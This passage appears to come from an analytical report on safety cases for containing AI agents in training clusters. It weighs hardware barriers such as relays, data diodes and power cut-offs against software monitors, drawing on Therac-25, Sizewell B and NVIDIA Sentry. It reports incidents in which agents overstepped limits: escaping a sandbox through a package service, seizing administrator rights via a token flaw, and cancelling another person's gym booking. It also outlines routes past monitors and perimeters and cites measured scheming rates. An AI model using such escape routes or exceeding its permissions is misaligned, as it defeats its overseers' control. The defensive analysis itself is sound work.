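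Developers can easily overlook how a safety control behaves when it loses power. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power failure drops the rods and stops the reaction. Some makers of network security devices instead fit a bypass that lets all traffic through during a power failure, because most customers would rather stay online. A developer who doesn't ask about this could install a barrier that lets traffic through when it fails.

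Many products, such as a separate processor that runs its own software, have properties from both columns of the table. The developer should therefore check each property and not rely on the word "hardware" in a product's description.

### The Therac-25 without its interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with the earlier Therac-20, which had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that kept the machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL did not duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied more on software, which one programmer had written over several years.

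The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Making X-rays takes a much stronger electron beam, which has to hit a metal target before it reaches the patient. In Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, an operator corrected a mistyped entry so quickly that the software set up parts of the machine for different treatments. The strong beam then struck the patients directly.

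AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying either figure. If the first figure was a probability per treatment, supporting it by the 3/*n* rule would take 300 billion treatments without that error. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, those hours would support only a claim that the rate of such failures was at most one per 900 hours.

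The Therac-20 contained the same software error that caused the Tyler deaths, but its hardware interlocks prevented injuries. At a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 had tripped repeatedly when new students used it. Because the interlocks prevented harm, the error went unnoticed, and staff learned what was causing the trips only after the accidents in Tyler.

The Therac-20's safety record was therefore the result of its software and interlocks together. The developer of the cluster could similarly misread its record by crediting the software alone. If the cluster runs for a year behind a relay without a harmful escape, that is weak evidence that the perimeter would be safe without the relay. The developer should also log every time the hardware stops something, because each one is a demand that the software failed to handle.

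After the Tyler accidents, AECL worked on repairing the software error, but in January 1987 a different error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the software reset to zero after 255, and the program skipped a safety check when the counter was at zero. Leveson and Turner conclude that repairing flaws one at a time had not made the machine safe, because "there will always be another bug".

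The eventual repairs included a circuit that measures the radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse if the level is unsafe. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. The circuit works regardless of which error caused the pulse, because the harm is a physical quantity that an instrument can measure. Few of the harms an agent might cause can be measured this way. For example, no instrument can measure how harmful a program is, although one can measure the volume of data leaving a building.

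### Reactors with a backup that is not a computer

Nuclear engineers faced the same choice when they began to use computers to shut down reactors. At Sizewell B, they kept a simpler, non-computerised system alongside the computer. A minister told the British Parliament that the computer-based system would protect against all faults, and the simpler one only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

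A hypothetical example shows why the backup could cover fewer faults. Suppose the computer fails on one demand in a thousand. If a fault occurs once in ten years, a reactor with only the computer would be unprotected against it once in 10,000 years, which is too often for a serious accident. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years, the interval is ten million years, so a second system is less necessary. The developer of the cluster can't limit the backup in the same way, because an agent may deliberately use a route that was rare in the past.

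*Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) reports that each of the two systems has four channels that measure the plant separately and vote. Shutting down the reactor takes two of the four votes, so a single faulty channel can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one.

If each of the four channels failed independently on 1 per cent of demands, three or more would fail together on about four demands in a million. A common cause that disabled all four on one demand in 10,000 would be 25 times as frequent. Daly and Orme (1992) likewise report in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* that common-cause failures, not random ones, limited the reliability that Sizewell's engineers claimed.

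The regulators still examined the computer closely. Another minister said, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, that the nuclear inspectors would not let the operator use the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. British inspectors have since treated one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate anyone could justify for a computer-based safety system. They start by assuming about one failure in ten demands unless the designers make a robust case for a lower rate.

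Those limits matter when a design uses computers for both its main protection and its backup. The UK EPR, the reactor type under construction at Hinkley Point C, originally relied on two computer systems. Even at the inspectors' limit of one failure in 10,000 for each system, the chance of both failing together would be one in 100 million only if their failures were independent. Their software might contain related mistakes. In 2009 the inspectors objected to how heavily the design relied on these systems and how closely they were connected. The designers, EDF and Areva, agreed to add a backup that contained no computers, which made it less important to show that the two computer systems were independent.

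A simple backup is possible because a few measurements indicate when a reactor is in trouble. EDF Energy's safety report for the UK EPR lists thermal power, temperature and coolant pressure among them. The developer of the cluster could apply the same design to the volume of outgoing data. If the export point normally releases less than a gigabyte a day, a fixed circuit could count the data and open the relay at two gigabytes to cut the connection, and only someone in the room could close it again. The circuit would stop a bulk theft of model weights even if an agent controlled the export program, but it would not stop something as small as a stolen password.

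The developer's safety case would have to cover everything the circuit depends on. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, counts supporting services, including maintenance, testing and calibration, as part of a safety system if their failure can impair it. For example, a technician who mistakenly set the limit to two terabytes would disable the backup even though every component still worked.

### Barriers designed for fires and crashes

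Nuclear weapon designers have made some of the strongest numerical claims for hardware. In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps, and an engineer at Sandia later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a detonation.

In 1968 the United States set limits on the probability that a weapon would detonate by accident. In normal conditions, the limit was one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or a fire, it was one in a million. Sandia's engineers then developed three principles for meeting these limits:

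- **Isolation:** a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that detonate the weapon.
- **Incompatibility:** only a signal unlike anything that an accident could produce opens the way through the barrier.
- **Inoperability:** if an accident is severe enough to destroy the barrier, it destroys a part that the weapon needs to detonate first.

Inoperability is the least familiar of these. Suppose the barrier withstands fire up to 600 degrees, but an essential electrical part fails at 250 degrees. By the time the barrier fails, the weapon can no longer detonate. Designers mount the two close together so that the same fire heats both, deliberately creating a common cause of failure that leaves the weapon safe.

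The designers could not burn a million weapons to check the target, so they relied on materials that melt or break down at known temperatures, and could measure the gap between those temperatures in a furnace. This evidence requires far fewer tests than the 3/*n* rule does, because it rests on physical laws that are the same in every fire.

All three principles have equivalents for an agent. A one-way cable can provide isolation. Incompatibility would mean that a barrier opens only in response to a signal an agent cannot produce. Agents produce text and network traffic, so an emailed approval would not qualify, but a metal key that someone turns in the room would. For inoperability, the developer could keep the cluster's credentials in a device that erases them if it loses contact with the monitor, so an agent that disables the monitor also loses its access.

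The numerical targets for weapon hardware do not transfer to software controls on AI agents. The one-in-a-million target covers accidents such as fires, whereas an agent might search for the signal that opens a barrier or persuade someone to open it. Weapon engineers treat deliberate misuse as a separate problem and address it with coded locks, guards and two-person rules.

### Enforcing "nothing leaves"

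A data diode is a network link that can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. The receiving end therefore cannot transmit, whatever account permissions or software rules are in place.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that testers normally put sandboxes behind a "hardware data diode" in high-security tests. He also asked why the agents had been able to use a caching service at all, since staff could have placed the packages the agents needed in a read-only location.

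OpenAI was already using hardware to isolate its agents. In a public talk on 1 July, before the break-in, one of its engineers explained that each sandbox ran in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and that processor features separated it from the physical host. The Stack notes that, on OpenAI's account, the package service failed, not this design.

In the offline cluster, the developer could install a data diode that lets data in but not out. Staff outside would choose and send the packages, and the agents could use whatever arrived but could not request anything else. Ordinary downloads depend on replies, so a program on each side would have to simulate them. The sender would not know whether a file had arrived and might have to send it several times. A malicious package could still attack the program on the receiving side, but it could not send anything back over the link.

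If a diode like this had been the only link, it would have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took to the internet in July. It would not have stopped them exchanging messages inside the cluster, because that traffic did not have to cross the link.

The finished model also has to leave. An outgoing diode would let it out, but would also carry anything else the export program sent. A person could instead carry the model out on a drive after the run, when the agents have stopped. Either way, someone still has to decide what may leave, and the hardware only ensures that it leaves by one route.

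A power cut-off supports a different claim, that the agents in the building will stop. It works even if an agent controls every server there. However, it discards any work since the last checkpoint, and it shuts down the monitor and its logging unless they have a separate power supply. It also doesn't stop code that an agent has already placed elsewhere. For example, switching off OpenAI's data centre in July would not have stopped code that its agents had already started on Hugging Face's servers.

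These devices are much less useful once an agent needs the internet. For example, an agent that orders spare parts for a company reads a supplier's catalogue over the same cable it would use to guess the password for the supplier's accounts. A relay on that cable can't block one activity without blocking the other, and encryption makes the two kinds of traffic look similar from outside.

The company could still limit how fast data leaves. If the agent's outgoing link can physically carry no more than a megabit a second, sending a terabyte of model weights would take about 93 days. The agent could order parts almost as quickly as before, but the limit would also do little to prevent it from guessing passwords, since both tasks send very little data.

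### How hardware fails

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a class of flaws in most modern processors. Since the 1990s, processors have saved time by guessing which instructions they will need next and starting on them early. A processor discards the results of wrong guesses, but the discarded work leaves traces in its cache, which a program can use to infer data that it has no permission to read.

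Spectre is a problem for any developer that relies on a processor to keep agents apart. The hidden channels that OpenAI's red team found in October also resulted from sharing hardware. The relay has no such flaw because it has only two states, not because it is hardware. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors, and its designers cannot test every combination of states, just as programmers cannot test every state of their software.

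Hardware also contains software. Most servers have a small management computer that lets staff restart them remotely, even when they are switched off. This computer has its own operating system and often its own network connection. If the developer's power cut-off works by sending a command to the management computer, an agent that took it over could ignore the command or turn the server back on. The developer should make the cut-off act on the electrical supply itself, which the management computer does not control.

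Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. A label such as "hardware interlock" is therefore not evidence that a device is independent of software. An assessor has to trace the circuit from the sensor to the switch and check for software at every point.

People can also carry data across an air gap, which is the complete absence of a network connection. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control computers were not connected to the internet. It probably arrived on a USB drive. Staff at an AI company could carry an agent's code out in the same way without realising it was harmful.

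Hardware also takes longer to repair. After Spectre, companies could change operating systems and firmware within weeks, though this sometimes slowed computers, but they could not alter the chips they had already sold. Sometimes the delay is partly organisational. American regulators declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986, and AECL did not submit the final version of its repair plan until July 1987. A barrier that takes months to correct could be a serious burden for a training project that changes every week, and staff might bypass it. But if engineers could correct a barrier remotely in minutes, an agent might be able to alter it too.

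### Where the proposals put the barrier

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), the most ambitious proposal, would build the barrier into the computer's hardware. The AI model and the software that supervises it would run on separate processor cores with separate memory, and no wires would connect the model's cores to the supervisor's memory. To use a network card or a graphics processor, the model would have to leave a request in a shared area, and the supervisor would decide whether to carry it out.

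This design removes many of the side channels that come from sharing a processor. The supervisor can also pause the model's cores, inspect their memory and prevent the model from adding new code to itself. Mickens and colleagues want the supervisor's software to be formally verified as well, despite the work involved.

Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the three lowest, the supervisor allows, restricts or blocks the model's communication. At the fourth, machinery disconnects the cables and the power, and staff can reconnect them. The fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the equipment, for example by flooding the building.

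Seven administrators control the isolation level. Five must agree to relax it, but three are enough to tighten it. If an agent had won over four of them, it still could not relax the isolation, and the other three could tighten it. The supervisor and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the machine goes offline, so a broken connection produces a safe state, as it does with the relay.

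Guillotine does not solve the problem of deciding when to act. Mickens and colleagues assume a trusted misbehaviour detector, which they treat as a "black box", so a harmful request that looks reasonable would get through. They also expect that a model might persuade technicians to tamper with the machine, so they call for tamper-evident parts and regular human inspections. The proposal covers models in use after training, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from a research environment. It would also need new processors, and Mickens and colleagues describe a design rather than a machine they have built.

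Other researchers want to put controls into AI chips. In one proposal, a chip stops after a set amount of work unless it receives a signed licence to continue. In another, a chip allows fast connections to at most a fixed number of other chips, which limits the size of the models its owner can train. These ideas mostly come from work on export controls and international agreements, so they guard against the chip's owner rather than an AI agent.

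A chip licence that expired every hour could help with containment, because an agent that blocked every stop command would still lose its computing power within the hour. But firmware would probably check the licence, and an agent that obtained the signing key could renew it indefinitely. The chip also performs the same arithmetic for a useful program as for an attack.

NVIDIA's proposal is the closest to ordinary use. In September 2026, the company introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines the OpenShell runtime with a monitor called Sentry (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes on the main processor, while Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles network traffic. Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026).

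In October, NVIDIA (2026) explained in more detail that BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the AI model. An agent that takes over the server would still have to send its requests through Sentry. Sentry can also read the memory in which the agent is running, so it does not depend on the agent's reports. This design is an improvement over a monitor on the same server, which an agent with full control could switch off.

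NVIDIA describes Sentry as a "security software framework". Its gateway is built on Envoy, an open-source program for handling network traffic, and it uses rules and AI models to make decisions. By the properties in the table at the start, Sentry is mostly a software-defined control in a better location. It has a vast number of possible states, its operators can update it quickly, and it can judge the meaning of traffic to some extent. It resembles the relay mainly in being out of the agent's reach, which depends on how well the operators protect the accounts that manage it.

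NVIDIA compares its platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating each page in a sandbox. The comparison is apt, but browser sandboxes are software, and browser makers regularly have to fix them.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* quotes Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, as saying that "from what we know" the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. That is possible, but the agents left through a permitted service, so Sentry's rules or AI models would have had to recognise this misuse. NVIDIA also sells the hardware and had agreed earlier that month to buy Hugging Face.

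The public evidence for Sentry is thin. The trial in which OpenShell rejected a faulty permission tested OpenShell rather than Sentry, and it lasted nine hours in total, going by the sessions Biometric Update lists. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details about what this means. That figure presumably excludes the time needed to recognise an attack that looks like normal work. Hardwareluxx's German report *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* regards it as an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect everything it should.

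Hardwareluxx also points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. This shared supplier is a possible common cause of failure, so a developer should not multiply the failure rates of OpenShell and Sentry without evidence that their failures are independent.

### Which claims could rest on hardware

The table applies these distinctions to claims a developer might want to make. "Partly" means that hardware could support the claim, but the developer would also need evidence about software or people.

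| Containment claim | Could it rest on hardware? | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| No data leaves the cluster over a network during training | Yes | A diode points inward, and inspectors have found no other cable or wireless device |
| Nobody can send a terabyte of weights out in less than three months | Yes | The only outgoing link cannot physically carry more than a megabit a second |
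| Every server in the building stops when staff cut the power | Yes | Regular tests of the cut-off, including any backup supply |
| Agents in separate virtual machines cannot communicate | Partly | They run on separate physical machines, and no shared service or storage connects them |
| An agent that controls its server cannot disable the monitor | Partly | The monitor has its own processor, and the agent cannot reach its firmware or management accounts |
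| Nobody can reopen the connection remotely | Partly | Only a switch in the room can close the relay, and staff cannot be talked into using it |
| Exported files contain nothing harmful | No | Someone or something has examined the contents |
| An agent uses its internet access only for its task | No | Access rules, monitoring and evidence about the agent's behaviour |
| The monitor recognises a harmful series of permitted actions | No | Blind tests with realistic attempts |
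| Code that has already reached an outside system stops running | No | The owner of that system can find it and shut it down |

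## How far to trust the argument itself

Even a claim that rests on hardware needs an argument, and the argument can contain a mistake. An inspector may have missed a cable, or the list of routes may be incomplete. A calculated failure rate leaves out the chance of such a mistake, because the calculation assumes the argument is right.

### A small number and a larger doubt

Suppose the developer of the offline cluster has argued that agents get past both the virtual machine and the perimeter on at most one demand in 10,000, and is 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the true probability of failure into two parts:

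P(failure) = P(sound) × P(failure if sound) + P(unsound) × P(failure if unsound)

The developer's argument supplies a figure only for the first part. Nobody knows how often the layers would fail if the argument were unsound. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, deal with this by assuming the worst, which is that the layers would then fail every time:

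0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

The failure probability may therefore be as high as about 1 per cent, a hundred times the claimed rate. Stronger layers barely lower this bound. If the developer claimed a rate of one failure in a billion with the same confidence, the bound would still be about 1 per cent. To support a claim of one in a million this way, the developer would have to be more than 99.9999 per cent sure of the whole argument, and nobody could honestly be that sure of a document hundreds of pages long.

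Ord and colleagues use the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test as an example. The bomb's yield was about two and a half times what its designers had predicted, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as practically inert. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, which was in a premise.

A doubt of 1 per cent is a guess, and it looks too low for AI containment. OpenAI called its environment highly isolated, and Anthropic believed that its test machines had no internet access. Few such arguments are on record and several have already been wrong, so a doubt of 10 per cent would be easier to defend, which would raise the bound to 10 per cent.

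The worst case is often too harsh, though, because layers that failed every time would fail the first test. If the layers have passed 300 randomly chosen demands, any high failure rate would probably have shown up, so the developer's 1 per cent doubt can only concern fairly low rates. The worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about one in 300, and the bound on the average failure rate falls from 1 per cent to about one in 9,000, close to the original claim.

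That improvement does not help if the argument is unsound because the tests did not resemble what the agents do, and running another 300 tests of the same kind would not make that problem any less likely.

The developer could also write a second argument that rests on different evidence, such as a proof alongside a test. If each argument had a 1 per cent chance of being unsound and the mistakes were independent, the chance that both were unsound would be 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied such pairs in an idealised example, and in one reasonably plausible case the second argument cut the doubt only to a third. They also found cases in which a supportive second argument lowered overall confidence. For example, if a red team that usually finds dozens of flaws reports none, the developer may reasonably suspect the red team's tools. In the cluster, both arguments would probably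 use the same list of routes, so a route missing from it would make both unsound.

### The Nimrod and the paper exercise

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished the year before.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He thought it had been the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades. But the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems, which prepared it, left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the Ministry of Defence's independent adviser, failed to stop any of this.

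Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision. The cluster's developer can check for this by listing what people changed because of the safety case. If it runs to hundreds of pages and nobody closed a route, moved a grader or delayed a run because of it, either the cluster had nothing to fix or the writers didn't look hard enough for problems.

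Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that confirmation bias will lead a person whose job is to show that a system is safe to notice the evidence for that and overlook or explain away the rest. She said engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a similar worry about AI. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. This is a fair description of good practice, but the writers of the Nimrod safety case also had good practice to follow. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues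 report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea, and they are surprised that AI researchers recommend using risk cases alongside safety cases.

### Looking for defeaters

Two newer methods try to build Leveson's advice into the safety case. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the writer lists reasons to doubt each step and then tries to eliminate them. Confidence comes from the doubts eliminated and not from the amount of supporting evidence. The method has three kinds of defeater, which might look like this for the claim that the perimeter stops the current model:

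- **Rebutting:** an agent got through the perimeter yesterday, so the claim is false.
- **Undermining:** the red team's log is missing half its attempts, so the evidence is unreliable.
- **Undercutting:** the log is accurate, but the red team used a weaker model, so the claim does not follow from it.

The writer can report the result as a fraction, such as nine defeaters eliminated out of ten. The fraction helps track the remaining work, but it is misleading as a score because a developer that searches hard and finds 40 defeaters may have a worse fraction than one that thought of three.

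Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets a stricter standard. The writer should actively search for doubts, be able to say that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision, and record the smaller ones that do remain. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the writer to ask how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a red team that usually finds 40 per cent of planted flaws finds nothing. If the perimeter had one real flaw, the team would still find nothing 60 per cent of the time. A developer who had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the perimeter was sound should now be only 62.5 per cent confident that it is.

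Recent incidents are a good source of defeaters. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, sort the failures of 2026 into ten types and argue that incidents often come from failures at several levels at once. In one of their examples, which comes from ordinary use, an Australian asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. It could not restore the booking when its user objected. A developer could ask, for every service in the cluster, whether the service itself rejects forbidden commands or the usual programs simply never send them.

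Another of their types is weak enforcement of permissions, as when OpenAI's agents used a token flaw to gain administrator rights. That suggests a defeater for the evidence from the 300 runs in which agents started outside their virtual machines and none got through the perimeter. The runs took place in a copy of the cluster, and the real host machines may hold credentials that the copy lacks. This defeater is undercutting because the test results are correct but may not apply to the real cluster.

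The developer searches the real machines and finds that engineers have left a maintenance token on 2 per cent of them. Anyone holding it can change the perimeter's rules. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine therefore gets through the perimeter on about 3 per cent of occasions instead of 1 per cent:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

The virtual machine still fails on one demand in a hundred, and the monitor and the staff each still miss one agent in a hundred. All three layers then fail together on three demands in a million, which is three times the target.

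That figure depends on agents finding the tokens by chance. If one agent finds a forgotten token and leaves it where others can read it, the perimeter no longer stops any agent that reaches it, and the combined rate rises to one in 10,000. If the token also lets its holder switch off the monitor, two of the three layers are gone and the rate rises to one in 100.

To answer the defeater, the developer deletes the tokens, makes maintenance access expire at the end of each session and adds to the tree the claim that no host machine holds a credential that can change another layer. A daily scan supplies the evidence for this claim. The scan may miss some credentials, so someone tests it by hiding 50 harmless tokens of different kinds on the machines. If the scan finds 48, the developer has to find out why it missed the other two. Once the scan is reliable, the real machines match the copy in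 this respect, and the 300 runs count as evidence again.

All of this analysis depended on somebody thinking of the tokens. A list of defeaters can be as incomplete as a list of routes, and the people who wrote the argument are badly placed to complete it. Leveson's criticism therefore still applies if the developer's own staff write the defeaters, approve the answers and are waiting to start a training run. It has much less force if the person searching for defeaters gains by finding a fault.

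### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out most of the work that supports one. In the older industries, the argument comes at the end of a long process of risk management. Engineers identify the hazards, reduce them, decide how much risk is tolerable and record each decision. They keep a hazard log, which lists every hazard and who is dealing with it. A named person, the risk owner, then accepts the remaining risk or pays to reduce it further.

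OpenAI's red team found slow hidden channels between virtual machines. If the cluster also had one, the developer would record it in the cluster's hazard log, along with the steps taken to address it and the manager who accepted the remaining risk. Under British practice, that manager would have to reduce the risk until further effort was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers already publish tests and reports containing some of this information, but they say AI lacks the regulations and industry standards from which engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements.

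They also object to dividing the argument by stage of development. AI researchers have proposed a separate safety case for pretraining, for instance, although decisions made during pretraining affect every later stage. They also dispute a suggestion that a developer's organisation and culture matter only for weaker models. The July incident supports them on this point, since staff saw the message board and let the evaluation continue. None of the AI safety-case work they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed.

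Their own worked case starts from the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by considering two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they argue from the controls applied during development, at deployment and afterwards. This lets a reader see whether a developer has done anything before release, which many earlier templates would not have shown.

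The case is much weaker as an argument that any system is safe. Its top goal covers all catastrophes, but it considers only two kinds, as examples. Its evidence comes from published research, such as work on filtering dangerous material out of training data, not from tests of a particular model. Readers still have to work out why a result about one model supports a claim about another, which is close to the fault Feakins and colleagues found in other people's templates.

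The two hazards are also connected, because a model that deceives its testers can hide what it knows about weapons. Evidence that it lacks dangerous knowledge therefore depends on first showing that it isn't deceptive. Aircraft engines don't behave better when they are being inspected, so practices borrowed from aviation need an extra step for AI. The writer has to go through the evidence and mark what would be worthless if the model were trying to mislead.

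The paper's treatment of remaining risk has a similar gap. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of other goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and say the developer might accept the remaining risk. Whether 1 per cent is acceptable depends on what the model can reach. If the model had a thousand opportunities a day, that rate could mean ten attempts a day, which the safeguards around the model would have to deal with.

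### When the argument expires

An argument that was sound in October may be unsound by November, because the model and the cluster keep changing. The developer should decide in advance which changes remove the support for which claims. Otherwise staff will have to decide during a run, when stopping is expensive.

| Change | Claims that lose their support | What has to happen before anyone relies on them again |
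|---|---|---|
| A stronger checkpoint | The layers work against this model (3.2), and the monitor is fast enough (4) | New red-team attacks, and new measurements of how quickly the model can get out |
| A new tool or service | The list of routes is complete (2) | A new search for routes, and tests of any it finds |
| A changed network rule | The approved perimeter is installed and stays in place (3.1 and 3.3) | A comparison with the approved rules, and attempts to reach forbidden addresses |
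| Lower monitorability | The monitor notices an escape (4) | Blind tests, scored with and without the model's reasoning |
| A new account that can control several layers | The remaining failures meet the target (5) | Removal of the account's access to all but one layer, or a new calculation |

In October, three American agencies similarly advised operators to confirm that monitors, logging, lists of permitted connections and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The developer could apply the same rule to any change in the table, whether or not there has been an incident.

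The first row is hard to apply during training because the model may change before a red-team campaign finishes. The developer needs a measure of strength and some margin, so that tests on one checkpoint cover later ones up to a stated limit.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Pachocki expects new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but he also expects the main current methods of checking alignment to decline further and more models to recognise tests. A developer could reasonably treat any argument that relies on those methods as expired once its models reach that range.

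Perplexity would be a poor trigger inside the cluster, though. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not reflect advances made outside pretraining, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a model much better at hacking without setting off the trigger. The share of planted flaws that each checkpoint can find and exploit would be closer to what the developer needs to know.

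A dynamic safety case links its claims to live measurements so that the developer learns when a claim stops being true. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) describe a continuous cycle: identify uncertain claims, monitor data that bears on them, analyse how the data affects confidence, and respond by changing the system or the argument. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) adapts the idea to AI with indicators borrowed from self-driving cars. Crossing an indicator's threshold means that a claim is false, even if nobody has been harmed.

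In the cluster, the program that keeps trying a forbidden address is already such an indicator for the claim that the perimeter stays in place. If it succeeds once, the claim is false. The claim about the monitor and the staff, which rests on 300 blind tests without a miss, needs more care. A single miss would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent, and the developer would need about 470 tests in total, with no further misses, to get back to 1 per cent. The developer must also fix the number of tests in advance, because it can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence if it keeps testing until the figure looks good.

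An agent could try to falsify the measurements. Lu and Bengio suggest a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and never writes anywhere the agent can read. They report no tests of this design, but it would suit a dynamic safety case, whose indicators are of little use if an agent can alter them.

Indicators can also become a formality. They cover only what somebody found easy to measure, and they can't detect a failure through a route that nobody has listed. A failed indicator also has to stop the run. If staff may carry on, as they did after the alert on 27 June, the run continues without a valid safety case.

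### Who should judge

The developer's own staff know the system best and can check a changed rule the same afternoon. Some companies in other industries also have internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes this for AI companies and lists harmful actions by unreleased autonomous systems among the risks. The strongest objection is that everyone involved still depends on the same company, so the board also suffers if a delay makes the company lose its lead over a competitor.

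Embedded assessors come from outside the company but work within it, as OpenAI's four will. They can see private evidence and keep up with a changing model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ranks such work on four assurance levels, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor. By its account, even the best current AI assessments lack features that are standard in more established industries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time.

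The main problem with embedded assessors is that the developer can usually decide what they see and whether to invite them back. METR's investigation produced the best account of the agents' behaviour, but did so under terms that OpenAI largely set. An assessor would be much harder to influence if it had a fixed contract and a right to publish, and if the developer had no say over the scope of the assessment.

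A government body has less reason to please the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the practices the institute considers most urgent now that risks appear during development. The institute wants to work with developers on best practice that might later inform formal standards, and says it is not trying to mandate requirements.

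An institute that only advises cannot refuse a bad argument. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. Its access can also depend on another government. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements.

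The AI Security Institute has had a containment failure of its own. During one of its cyber evaluations, agents took sustained action against real people outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most work after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs evaluations. The failure doesn't disqualify the institute as a judge, and may have made its staff more sceptical of other people's claims about sandboxes, but an assessor that runs dangerous tests also needs a safety case.

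The American practices of October are also voluntary. They call for independent external auditors and a structured risk assessment before anyone starts or resumes a run, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The company's leaders still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

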